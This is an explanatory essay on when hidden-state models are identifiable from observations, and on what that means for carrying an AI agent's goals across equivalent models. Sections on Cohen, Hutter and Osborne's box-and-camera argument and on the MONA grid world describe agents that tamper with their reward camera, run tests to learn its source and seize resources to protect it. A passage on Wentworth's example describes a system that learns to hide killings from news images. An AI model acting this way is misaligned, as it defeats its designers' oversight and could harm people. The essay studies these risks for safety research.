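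The second explanation comes from the first by a change of basis. Each new coin is a mixture of the old ones. For example, the coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time is three quarters the two-headed coin and one quarter the two-tailed coin. In general, we can insert *P*⁻¹*P* between neighbouring tables in the product above, where *P* is an invertible matrix whose rows each sum to one. This doesn't change the probability of the sequence, because *P*⁻¹*P* is the identity matrix. Regrouping the factors gives new tables *PM*ₓ*P*⁻¹ and a new starting row *bP*⁻¹.

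To describe a possible mechanism, the new tables must contain no negative numbers, and each must split again into the chance that a state produces *x* and the chances of moving to each next state. Most choices of *P* fail these tests. If *P* only reorders the states, the result is the same mechanism with its states relabelled. Any other *P* that passes gives a different mechanism with the same output.

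Memory in the hidden process can rule out such alternatives. Suppose the person sometimes flips the same coin again. They keep the coin 60 percent of the time with the two-headed and two-tailed coins, and 90 percent of the time with the other pair.

| | Coins of 100% and 0% heads | Coins of 75% and 25% heads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping the coin | 60% | 90% |
| Heads on one flip | 50% | 50% |
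| Two heads in a row | 30% | 30% |
| Three heads in a row | 18% | 19.5% |

Someone could eventually tell these boxes apart by recording runs of three flips, but never by recording only pairs. If the person draws at random before every flip, longer runs don't help, because both boxes then produce independent fair flips.

### When three observations are enough

The step from two observations to three reflects a general result. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, prove that the distribution of three consecutive observations determines the whole model, up to relabelling, under three conditions:

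- The learner knows the number of hidden states.
- The matrix of transition probabilities has full rank, which means that no row is a weighted combination of the others.
- The states' observation distributions are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted combination of the others either.

The box with a random draw before every flip fails the second condition, because each coin's chance of coming next does not depend on which coin the person just used.

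Three consecutive observations work because they are independent of each other once the middle hidden state is known, so each gives a separate view of that state. A theorem by Joseph Kruskal shows when a three-way table of probabilities splits into hidden classes in only one way. Allman and colleagues report Kruskal's remark that two-way tables have no such unique split.

Many models don't meet the rank conditions. For example, a model with ten hidden states and only two possible observations can't have ten linearly independent observation distributions. Longer runs of observations can make up for this. Allman and colleagues give a new proof that hidden Markov models with *r* states are "generically" identifiable, a result that goes back to Petrie's work about 40 years earlier. They show that the distribution of 2*r* − 1 consecutive observations is enough. Shorter runs will do when there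 are more possible observations. With *κ* possible observations, runs of 2*k* + 1 are enough if the binomial coefficient C(*k* + *κ* − 1, *κ* − 1) is at least *r*. For a ten-state model, runs of 19 are therefore enough with two possible observations, and runs of three are enough with eleven.

These numbers refer to the length of the runs, not the amount of data. The theorems assume that the learner knows exactly how often each possible run occurs, which in practice takes a great many observations.

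"Generically" means that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible parameters. If every probability were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. Allman and colleagues conclude that statisticians are unlikely to run into one. That is reasonable if nothing pushes the parameters towards special values, but many systems have special values built in.

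### States that look alike

Two hidden states are aliased if every observation is as likely in one as in the other. Real systems often have aliased states, although random parameters would never make two states match so exactly. Weiss and Nadler mention ion channels, the pores that let current through a cell membrane. A channel can have several closed states, and an electrode measures no current in any of them. Two places in a building may also look the same to a robot's sensors.

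Some aliased states are redundant. *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) shows how to split a state into two copies, sending a share λ of the arrivals to the first copy and the rest to the second. Every λ between 0 and 1 gives a different transition matrix with the same observations, and only the total flow into the pair stays fixed. There are infinitely many such matrices but only finitely many relabellings, so these can't all be the same model under different names. *Entropy-Rate Selection for Partially Observed Processes* (2026) similarly proves that any ordinary two-symbol Markov chain, which needs only two states, has infinitely many versions with two hidden states behind each symbol.

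A learner that prefers the smallest model would never split a state in this way, but it can still fail to identify the mechanism. Weiss and Nadler study models with exactly two aliased states that no smaller model can replace. The two states must differ in where they lead, since otherwise they could be merged. If every transition in such a model has a positive probability, infinitely many other models of the same size produce the same observations. Observations therefore usually can't identify the mechanism in this class of models. The "generic" theorem doesn't apply, because the whole class lies inside its zero-volume set of exceptions.

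Impossible transitions can make a model identifiable. Weiss and Nadler simulate a four-state model in which several transitions have probability zero. Any mixing of its two aliased states would make some probability negative, so the model is identifiable. In their simulations, 1,000 observations were enough to establish, almost without error, that what looked like one state was two.

### Sense, float and reset

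An agent's actions could in principle reveal what passive observation can't, but Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) prove in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* that they don't always. Their counterexample has three hidden positions on a line (left, middle and right) and three actions. *Sense* returns 1 at the left end and 0 elsewhere, without moving the system. *Reset* returns the same reading as *Sense*, then moves the system to the left end. *Float* always returns 0 and moves the system at random.

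The table gives the percent chance that a float ends at the left, middle or right. Model A is the original system. Model B is the second system that Shaw and colleagues derive from it, with two labels swapped to make the comparison easier. Model C uses the same kind of change of basis with more mixing.

| Float starts from | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 40 / 50 / 10 | 40 / 52.6 / 7.4 | 40 / 60 / 0 |
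| Middle | 50 / 10 / 40 | 47.5 / 12.6 / 39.9 | 41.7 / 20 / 38.3 |
| Right | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 52.6 / 47.4 | 0 / 60 / 40 |

If an agent resets the system, floats twice and then senses, the chance of a 1 in model A is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0, or 41 percent. The middle term, 0.5 × 0.5, is the chance of reaching the left end through the middle. In model B, the agent is more likely to reach the middle (0.526) but less likely to move from there to the left end (0.475), so the product is still 0.25. In model C, the product is 0.6 × 0.417, also 0.25. All three models therefore predict 41 percent. After three floats, they all predict 31.4 percent.

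The match holds for every sequence of actions because the "middle" in models B and C is a mixture of positions in model A. Model B's middle behaves like model A's middle 95 percent of the time and like model A's right end the other 5 percent. For model C, the shares are five sixths and one sixth. Sensing and resetting work the same way in the middle and at the right end, so mixing these two positions leaves both actions unchanged. Only the float probabilities have to change, and they remain valid for any right-end share from zero to one sixth. Infinitely many three-state models therefore produce the same observations.

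Model C shows the effect of the mixing most clearly. The data don't even determine whether an agent should be sure of one state or uncertain between two. Suppose the agent resets the system, floats once and senses a 0. With model A, it concludes that the system is in the middle with probability 5/6 and at the right end with probability 1/6. With model C, it is certain that the system is in the middle. Both models predict that the next float will reach the left end with probability 41.7 percent.

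The disagreement could have serious consequences if the three positions are real places and the right end is the edge of a cliff, where a lorry may be about to roll off. Under model A, a single float from the left end has a 10 percent chance of reaching the edge, while under model C it has no chance. If model A is true, an agent with model C will keep treating that float as safe, and its sensor readings will never contradict this belief.

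Stanford replied to van Fraassen's example that scientists can drop a claim that makes no difference to their predictions. This works for the pump behind the welded lid, at least for predictions about the needle, but not here, because no model with fewer than three states makes the same predictions and each of these models uses all three of its states.

In the version of the task that Shaw and colleagues use for planning, the agent receives a reward whenever it acts from the middle. If the agent could observe that reward in the counterexample, it would be able to tell the middle from the right end and rule out the mixtures.

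### What the data still fix

Shaw and colleagues also show how much an agent can learn despite this. Their method starts with a large table giving the probability of each possible future after each possible past. Under their assumptions, the rank of this table equals the number of hidden states, so an agent with enough data can work out that there are three hidden states. The agent can then recover the observation probabilities and group the states that look alike.

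The grouping relies on actions with full-rank transition matrices, which keep different beliefs about the current state distinct after the action. Floating and sensing qualify, but resetting doesn't, because it sends every state to the left end. Shaw and colleagues argue that full-rank actions are common in robotics. An action that either moves the system to a definite next state or fails and leaves it where it was has a full-rank matrix unless its chance of success is exactly one half or one.

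The agent recovers the probability of each group after any history. In the example, the left end forms one group, and the middle and right end form the other. After one float from the left, every model gives these groups probabilities of 40 and 60 percent, but the data don't determine how the 60 percent is split between the middle and the right end. If each state has its own pattern of observations across the full-rank actions, every group contains one state and the agent can recover the full model. This is the case in Tiger, a standard test problem in which an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger.

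Shaw and colleagues compared this method experimentally with expectation-maximization, a common procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model to make the data more probable. Expectation-maximization consistently produced models that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong hidden probabilities. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a fitted model has the right mechanism, even when enough data would determine that mechanism.

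In the experiments, this did no harm when the observations included rewards. Planners then did about equally well with the true model, the recovered model and a purely predictive model that had no explicit hidden states. They only needed to predict their rewards, and any equivalent model can do that.

### One interface, many machines

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) defines an agent's interface as the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. The interface describes everything the agent could find out by acting and observing, but it contains no hidden states. Two POMDPs are observationally equivalent exactly when they have the same interface.

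Their title refers to a thought experiment about a brain in a vat, wired to a computer that gives it plausible sensations. The brain can't tell that it has no body, because it only has access to its inputs and outputs. Rosas and colleagues want to use this limitation to test AI systems in simulated worlds before release. If two simulations have the same interface but one takes less compute, no agent, however clever, can tell them apart.

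A simulation needs a machine with a memory to produce an interface. Rosas and colleagues use transducers, which take an action as input, output an observation and update an internal state, with probabilities that depend only on the action and the current state. POMDPs are one kind of transducer. Every interface that doesn't let future actions affect past outcomes can be produced by at least one transducer, because a transducer can use the entire history of actions and observations as its state.

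Their main example is a robot with a deck of cards. It can move the top card to the back or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. One machine for this interface tracks the exact order of the cards, which has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possibilities for a standard deck of 52. But the suits and numbers never affect what the robot sees. A deck of 26 blank red and 26 blank black cards would give it the same experience, and there are only about 5 × 10¹⁴ ways to order the colours.

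Rosas and colleagues suggest that the robot needs to remember even less, only how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. These counts are enough for the first pass through the deck. After 52 cards, however, the colours repeat in the same order, so a perfect predictor has to remember the order too.

Bisimulation is a standard way to shrink a machine by merging states that behave alike. Two states can merge if, for every action, they give each observation the same probability and lead to each group of merged states with the same probability. Merging all the decks with the same order of colours is a bisimulation.

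Machines for the same interface do not always shrink to the same smallest machine, so shrinking them cannot always identify the real mechanism. Models A, B and C differ, yet none of them can shrink any further. In each model, no two states behave alike, because a float can reach the left end from the middle but not from the right.

Merging can also stop too early. For example, model A could have a fourth state that behaves exactly like an even chance of being in the middle or at the right end. A designer could delete this state by sending half of its arrivals to each of those positions. Bisimulation would keep it, because its predictions don't match those of any other single state. Rosas and colleagues say they know of no general method for finding the smallest ordinary transducer directly.

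If the designer allows negative "probabilities", a general method always reaches the smallest possible number of states, as Rosas and colleagues explain. But nobody can simulate the resulting machine step by step or interpret it, since nothing can happen with a probability of −5 percent. Such numbers already appear in the conversion between models A and B. Certainty of being in model A's middle converts to a weight of 1.053 on model B's middle and −0.053 on its right end. This never causes trouble in practice, because an agent with model A that starts from a reset never becomes more than five sixths sure that it is in the middle.

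### The smallest predictive model

The result is different for models whose states depend only on what the agent has already done and observed. One such model is the epsilon-transducer, which Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield described in 2015. It treats two histories as the same state if, for every future sequence of actions, each future sequence of observations is equally likely after either history.

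In the float example, a history that ends with a reset belongs to the same group as one that ends with a sense reading of 1, because both leave the system at the left end. Adding one float puts the history in a second group, and adding another puts it in a third. As the floats continue, the chance that the next sense returns a 1 goes from 40 percent to 41, then 31.4, then 31.6, and approaches 29.8 percent without repeating a value. The epsilon-transducer therefore has infinitely many states, although models A, B and C each need only three.

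It is unique, up to relabelling, because its definition refers only to histories and predictions, which belong to the interface. Rosas and colleagues call a model of an interface predictive if its state contains no information about the future beyond what is in the history, and they prove that merging equivalent states turns any such model into this same machine. An agent's Bayesian beliefs about the hidden state always form a predictive model. If one agent tracks its beliefs with model A and another uses model C, they may describe their situation differently, but merging the beliefs that lead to the same predictions gives both agents the same machine.

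Enough data of the right kind can therefore bring all ideal predictors to agree on what they will observe, but not on what produces the observations. Suppose a Bayesian agent considers models A and C equally likely. After a reset and one float, it gives the right end a probability of 5 percent, halfway between model A's 10 percent and model C's zero. A million more observations won't change that estimate. Extra assumptions about the hidden variable, such as those behind natural latents, can narrow the choice between models.

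## Why the choice between equally predictive models matters to an agent's goals

If two models make the same predictions about everything an agent could observe, it may seem not to matter which one the agent uses. For some goals this is right. Suppose the watering robot's only goal is to keep its needle at 10. The value of a policy π is then

value of π = Σₕ *P*(*h* | π) × *U*(*h*)

where the sum runs over all possible histories *h*, and *U*(*h*) measures how well each one meets the goal. Observationally equivalent models agree on every *P*(*h* | π), so they give every policy the same value, and the robot would plan the same way with either.

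The argument fails when the goal depends on a hidden variable, such as the water in the tank. The robot then needs the probability of each hidden state given its history, and equivalent models can give different probabilities. In the float example with the cliff, a float from the left end reaches the edge 10 percent of the time in model A and never in model C. Suppose a float is worth 1 to the agent and reaching the edge subtracts 15 from that value. Under model A, floating is worth 1 − 0.10 × 15 = −0.5, so the agent stays put. Under model C it is worth 1, so the agent floats. An agent that considers the two models equally likely also floats, because 1 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.25. It would stay put only if it gave model A a probability above two thirds. No observation can change that probability, so the decision will always depend on the agent's prior.

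Kosoy (2019) takes the objection further in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. The paper argues that if no experiment could distinguish two states, valuing one above the other is like caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition changes nothing in the world. Kosoy proposes attaching rewards only to states defined by their observable consequences, as the epsilon-transducer's states are. A goal would then mean the same thing in every equivalent model. However, the person who gave an agent its goal may be able to observe things that the agent can't. The water would remain a legitimate goal as long as the robot could open the lid, but the rule would exclude it if the lid were welded shut, even though the plants' owner could still see them wilt.

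### The pointers problem

People's goals are mostly about hidden variables. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of someone who went missing ten years ago. A friend may want the missing person to be living happily, and not just want to believe it, even if the friend will never find out. Trees and cars are hidden variables too, because people infer them from light and sound.

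This makes it hard to pass a goal to an agent that has a different model. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the environment, or in the other agent's model, correspond to the hidden variables in the first agent's model, and what "correspond" means. Some variables correspond to nothing. If a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, nothing can satisfy that wish. Other variables seem to match real patterns. Even a machine with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees.

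Wentworth imagines an AI system that learns what people want by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they can't object to killings that the pictures leave out. The system may conclude that people want killings kept out of the news. It would then have learned what makes people rank a world highly, which differs from what they value.

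The system could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they would have to predict the results with their own models. Those models may be inaccurate or may not include the action, as a premodern thinker's model didn't include genetic engineering. The system can't fully infer people's values from their behaviour either. Behaviour depends only on people's estimates of the hidden variables, and it gives no information about how much they value things their choices don't affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

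The system may therefore predict poorly if it plans with a person's model, but if it plans with its own, the person's goal may have no definite meaning in that model.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

A single agent meets the same problem when it replaces its own model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. He describes an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the motion of atoms. If the agent switches from classical to quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic objects in its model, and it may not know how to apply its goal.

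De Blanc's solution applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. A map φ translates each state of the new model into probabilities over the states of the old one, and the new state's utility is the average utility of those old states, weighted by the probabilities. A second map translates old states into new ones. A search program adjusts both maps until each model simulates the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, applying an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as applying the action directly. Translated states should also produce nearly the same sensor readings as the original states. De Blanc measures the mismatches by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

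He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place about evenly between the two old inner places. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets zero, which is what most people would expect.

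De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

The method can also damage a goal when the agent replaces a wrong model with the right one. Suppose the watering robot starts with the water model and wants ten litres in the tank, then learns that the counter model is correct. In the old model, only a tank with ten litres gives a reading of 10. To match the readings, φ has to translate every new state with a count of 10 into "ten litres", even if the tank is dry. The robot's goal therefore becomes keeping the count at 10, because the method transfers the goal to whatever explains the readings in the new model, which is no longer the water.

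An agent can avoid ontological crises if its goal refers only to its observations, because the possible observations stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed, works this way and always maximizes the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reward is only a proxy for the changes the agent's builders want, and the agent may try to manipulate the reward.

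### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses what an advanced agent would conclude about its reward. In the paper's main example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the world is. A camera reads the display, and a computer passes the reading to the agent as its reward.

Two explanations fit everything the agent has experienced. In the distal explanation, the reward is the number the box displays, while in the proximal explanation, it is the number the camera captures. These numbers have always matched, so past rewards don't favour either explanation.

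The two explanations lead to different actions. An agent that is sure of the distal explanation will try to improve the world, because nothing else raises the number on the box. If the proximal explanation is right, the agent can also get the maximum reward by showing the camera a 1.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (Cohen and Hutter, The Conversation, 2022) describes how the agent could test the two explanations. The agent puts a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, and its reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal explanation. No test of this kind can refute the proximal explanation, because the reward always comes through the camera.

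The agent's new model is correct, because the camera does determine its reward, but it leads the agent to the wrong goal. The designers meant the reward to give the agent information about the world, whereas the agent now treats the camera's reading as the goal.

The argument that such an agent would be catastrophic for humanity depends on six assumptions. Cohen discusses them, and some cases where they fail, in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

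| Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Narrow tasks that don't require such reasoning |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents designed to plan differently, including one of Cohen's |
| 3. It doesn't start out considering the distal explanation far more plausible | A program that only plays chess |
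| 4. Testing the explanations costs it little | Agents that plan only a few rewards ahead |
| 5. Some available course of action would give it enough power to secure its reward | Agents sealed in a room with their operator |
| 6. It can beat a weaker opponent whenever winning is possible | Cohen gives no exception |

Under Assumptions 1 to 4, the agent runs the test and adopts the proximal explanation. Assumptions 5 and 6 make this disastrous. An agent that wants to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, but people need some of that energy to grow food.

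Whether Assumption 3 holds depends on what the agent already has to model. For a chess program, "winning brings reward" is much simpler than an explanation involving a planet, a computer and a way to tamper with it. An agent that already models computers and cameras for its work needs little extra detail to represent the proximal explanation.

An agent that initially strongly favors the distal explanation may still run a test if it plans far enough ahead. Suppose the box usually displays 0.6 and a test loses the agent 0.5 in reward. If the proximal explanation is true, showing the camera a 1 would gain the agent 0.4 per step. If that explanation has probability *p* and the agent cares about the next *N* steps, a test is worthwhile when 0.4*pN* is more than 0.5, or *N* is more than 1.25/*p*. With even odds, three steps are enough. With a simplicity prior and a proximal explanation 30 bits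 longer than the distal one, *p* is about one in a billion, so the agent would have to care about the next 1.3 billion steps or so, which is about 42 years at one step per second. An agent that cares only about the next hour would never run the test, while one that gives equal weight to all future rewards would. This calculation ignores the risk that people notice the test and switch the agent off.

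Designers could try to rule out the proximal explanation by covering the camera themselves and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen thinks enough moves like this might make the proximal explanation too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to investigate this possibility.

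*MONA* (2025) tests short planning horizons, which undermine assumption 4, in a small grid world with two blocks, where an agent earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. If the agent first uses a block to obstruct the camera's view, it can collect the reward more than once. Each step subtracts 0.01, so a ten-step detour loses only 0.1, and an agent planning over a long horizon can earn more by blocking the camera. The agent computes its plan from the rules of the grid, so this doesn't test whether a learner would arrive at the proximal explanation by itself.

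### Whether trained agents aim at reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and rejects the premise that a trained agent tries to maximize reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. The reward strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognize trash, pick it up and put it away. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but training has not given it a tendency to seek the button. It may even avoid pressing the button, because the resulting changes could make it stop putting trash away.

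Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he doesn't expect real trained systems to resemble AIXI. In 2023 he added that his essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without learning an environment model. His objection is therefore weaker against an agent that predicts its future rewards with a model and chooses actions to maximize them. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed more broadly, arguing that many reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward.

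Cohen replies that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks has to learn what counts as success while it works. A program that plays one new video game after another needs some observation, such as the score, to learn how well it is doing. The program can interfere with that observation, whatever people call it.

Turner and Cohen also disagree about evolution. Turner points out that evolution selected people for reproductive success without making it their main goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can only try out behaviour in the real world, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with an environment model could test a policy in many imagined situations.

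Part of the dispute is about words, because in Cohen's terms a chess program whose goal is simply to win is an agent with an overwhelming initial bias towards the explanation that winning brings reward. The remaining question is whether training an agent for a wide range of tasks produces a bias that strong, which is the same question assumption 3 raises.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows which hidden variables carry over to any other model that explains the same observations. In the paper, two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two sets of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables.

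A variable mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂ if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given its value. For example, the bias of a coin mediates between two batches of flips, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from the other. A variable is redundant if either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone is enough to determine it. For example, the colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, since any patch reveals the colour.

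A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is nearly a natural latent. It is redundant because measuring any modest chunk of the gas gives a good estimate of it, and it mediates because the detailed states of well-separated chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is fixed.

The main step in the proof is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Let *M* be a mediator and *R* a redundant variable, so that *R* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). Given *M*, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. Suppose that, given *M*, *R* equals some value *r* with probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Then, with probability *p*(1 − *p*) > 0, *f*₁(*X*₁) would equal *r* and *f*₂(*X*₂) would not. But these two values are always equal, so *M* must leave only one possible value for *R*.

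Now suppose that Alice's and Bob's hidden variables are both mediators. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent. If hers is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. Conversely, suppose Alice can be certain. Bob could use *X*₁ as his mediator, because *X*₁ trivially mediates between itself and *X*₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of *X*₁ alone. He could also use *X*₂, so her variable must also be a function of *X*₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

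This explains part of what happened in the float example. Either of two consecutive *Sense* readings shows whether the system is at the left end, and that fact determines both readings. Being at the left end is therefore a natural latent, and models A, B and C agree about it. The difference between the middle and the right end is not redundant, since both positions give a 0, and the models disagree about exactly this difference. A goal of staying at the left end would survive a switch between the models, but a goal of staying off the right end might not.

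### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions for variables that meet the conditions only approximately. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. Before the first flip, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely.

The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The majority result of the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first majority is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Most of it comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. These coins make up 6 percent of the prior, and their majority is close to a toss-up, so a rough estimate of the average uncertainty is 0.06 bits.

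The bound in the approximate theorem is the mediation error, which is zero here, plus twice the redundancy error. Someone who knows the bias therefore has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority on average, and the actual figure is about 0.041 bits. The same bound holds for any other hidden variable that fully explains the connection between the batches, such as the coin's shape. The majority is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches, but a goal that refers to it would still carry over to all these models with little ambiguity.

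### When natural latents do not help

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some function of *X*₁ always equals some function of *X*₂, and the observations are independent given that shared value. The boxes of coins that sometimes reuse a coin don't meet these conditions. Two flips in a row can come out in any combination, so a function of the first can always equal a function of the second only if both functions are constant. But the flips are correlated, so they aren't independent given a constant.

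Useful natural latents are usually approximate, and the size of the error matters. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* deals with stochastic natural latents, which the observations need not determine completely. Researchers can look for them in a dataset by finding three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The post's 2025 proof that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one had a flaw. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, gives a computer-checked proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with at most 1,771 times the total error. Contributors have since reduced this factor to 96. If a stochastic natural latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, there is a deterministic one with an error of at most 0.096 bits, down from 1.77 bits under the original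 factor.

The theory also needs better examples. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says the existing ones are too few and only loosely connected to the mathematics. The researchers behind natural latents call the idea a major foothold in *The Plan*, their 2025 update, but say their main focus has shifted.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the observations. Suppose a watering robot looks under the lid every day while the pump works. The needle and the water level always match, so their shared value is a natural latent over the two. But the count and the water both equal that value, so a translation based on these days could turn a goal about water into a goal about the count. The mistake would matter only after the pump blocked, when the counter model and the water model would predict different relationships between the needle and the water level. Similarly, the number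 on the magic box and the number the camera sees are interchangeable until someone puts a sheet of paper between the box and the camera.

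## Models that agree on past data and disagree about untried actions

Models A, B and C in the float example make the same predictions whatever the agent does. More often, two models agree only about the actions that someone has already taken. Some other action would tell them apart, so they aren't observationally equivalent. But a learner that has only the existing record can't distinguish them, and when it plans, it may need to know what those other actions would do.

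### One policy fixes only a sum

Suppose the state of a system is a single number *z*, and the agent's action *a* is also a number. The true next state is

*z*′ = 0.5*z* + 0.4*a* + noise

The agent always chooses *a* = *z*, so the next state is always 0.9*z* plus noise. Any model whose two coefficients add up to 0.9 predicts this equally well. One such model is *z*′ = 0.1*z* + 0.8*a*, with the same noise. No amount of this data changes the odds between the two models.

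The models disagree as soon as the agent does something else. If it chooses *a* = −*z*, the true average next state is 0.1*z*, but the rival model predicts −0.7*z*. Suppose the state is 1 and the agent wants to bring it to zero in one step. The right action is −1.25, but an agent planning with the rival model would choose −0.125 and end up at 0.45 on average.

The same thing happens when the state *z* and the action *a* are lists of numbers. If the next state is *Az* + *Ba* plus noise, where *A* and *B* are matrices, and the policy is always *a* = *Kz*, the data determine only the combination *A* + *BK*. They don't show how much of the change comes from the state and how much from the action.

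### A little exploration and a large error

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* gives conditions under which a learner can separate the two effects, even if it never observes the state directly. The learner receives an observation *x* = *g*(*z*), where *g* is an unknown function that scrambles the state *z* without losing any information. One neural network turns each observation into a code, and another predicts the next code from the current code and the action. Training minimizes the prediction error while keeping the distribution of codes Gaussian, with the same spread in every direction. The paper proves that a learner that fully achieves both training goals recovers the hidden state, up to rotation or reflection, and the average effect of every action, if two conditions hold.

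The first condition concerns the state and requires the smallest predictable share of variance among the hidden variables to exceed the square of the largest. Suppose the current state and action together predict 60 percent of the variance of one hidden variable at the next step. They can then predict at most 0.6², or 36 percent, of the variance of a curved function of that variable, such as its square. If they predict only 30 percent of the variance of a second hidden variable, which violates the condition, the learner might do better by coding a curved function of the first variable and neglecting the second.

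The second condition is that the action must still vary once the state is known, in every direction the action can take. The policy *a* = *z* fails this test because the state determines the action completely. The paper considers policies of the form

*a* = √(1 − σ²) *Kz* + σ*η*

where *η* is random noise. The number σ runs from 0, where the policy has no randomness, to 1, where the action has nothing to do with the state. For a given state, the action has a variance of σ².

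Any σ above zero is enough in principle, but a small σ gives the learner little protection against mistakes. For any error δ, the paper constructs a predictor whose mean squared error is δ on the policy's usual actions and δ/σ² on actions that vary more widely, with a variance of 1 around the policy's average choice. The second error is 100 times the first when σ is 0.1 and 10,000 times the first when σ is 0.01.

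The single-number system shows where the factor comes from. With *K* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the policy's average action is 0.995*z*. The rival model *z*′ = 0.102*z* + 0.8*a* is wrong by 0.4 times the difference between the action and this average. On the usual data, this difference has a variance of 0.01, so the mean squared error is 0.4² × 0.01 = 0.0016. On the wider actions, the variance is 1, so the mean squared error is 0.16.

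The smaller error is hard to notice. If the noise in the system has a variance of 0.19, the rival's total prediction error on the usual data is less than 1 percent higher than the true model's. A Bayesian learner would typically need a little over 1,000 steps to collect evidence of 81 to 1 against the rival. With the wider actions, it would need only 10 or 11 steps.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it, and it doesn't set an upper limit on the error of other predictors. The paper therefore also reports results for networks trained on 100,000 transitions at each of six values of σ, using a system with two hidden variables and four scrambling functions. The networks recovered the hidden state well at every value of σ. At σ = 0, however, they made accurate predictions for the usual actions but large errors for others, and they mixed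 up the effects of the state and the action. Both problems shrank as σ rose.

These errors also affected planning. A planner used each network to predict where 210 sequences of six actions would lead, then carried out the sequence whose predicted end point was closest to a goal. When the training actions varied little, the system could finish far from where the network had predicted, but when they varied a lot, the planner reached its goals almost exactly.

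The setting is favourable because the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian, and every observation contains the whole state. The watering robot doesn't meet the last condition, because its needle doesn't show whether the pump is blocked. An agent like that would face the problem of untried actions as well as hidden mechanisms that its observations can't separate.

### Data from an agent with a goal

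A competent agent tends to produce the least helpful kind of data, because its actions follow closely from the state and keep the state in regions that suit its goal. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, tested how keeping the state in such regions changes what a network learns about hidden states. LeJEPA is a training method that gives nearby moments similar codes while keeping the overall distribution of codes Gaussian. They prove that LeJEPA recovers independent Gaussian hidden variables, up to rotation or reflection, when those variables wander randomly around a central value.

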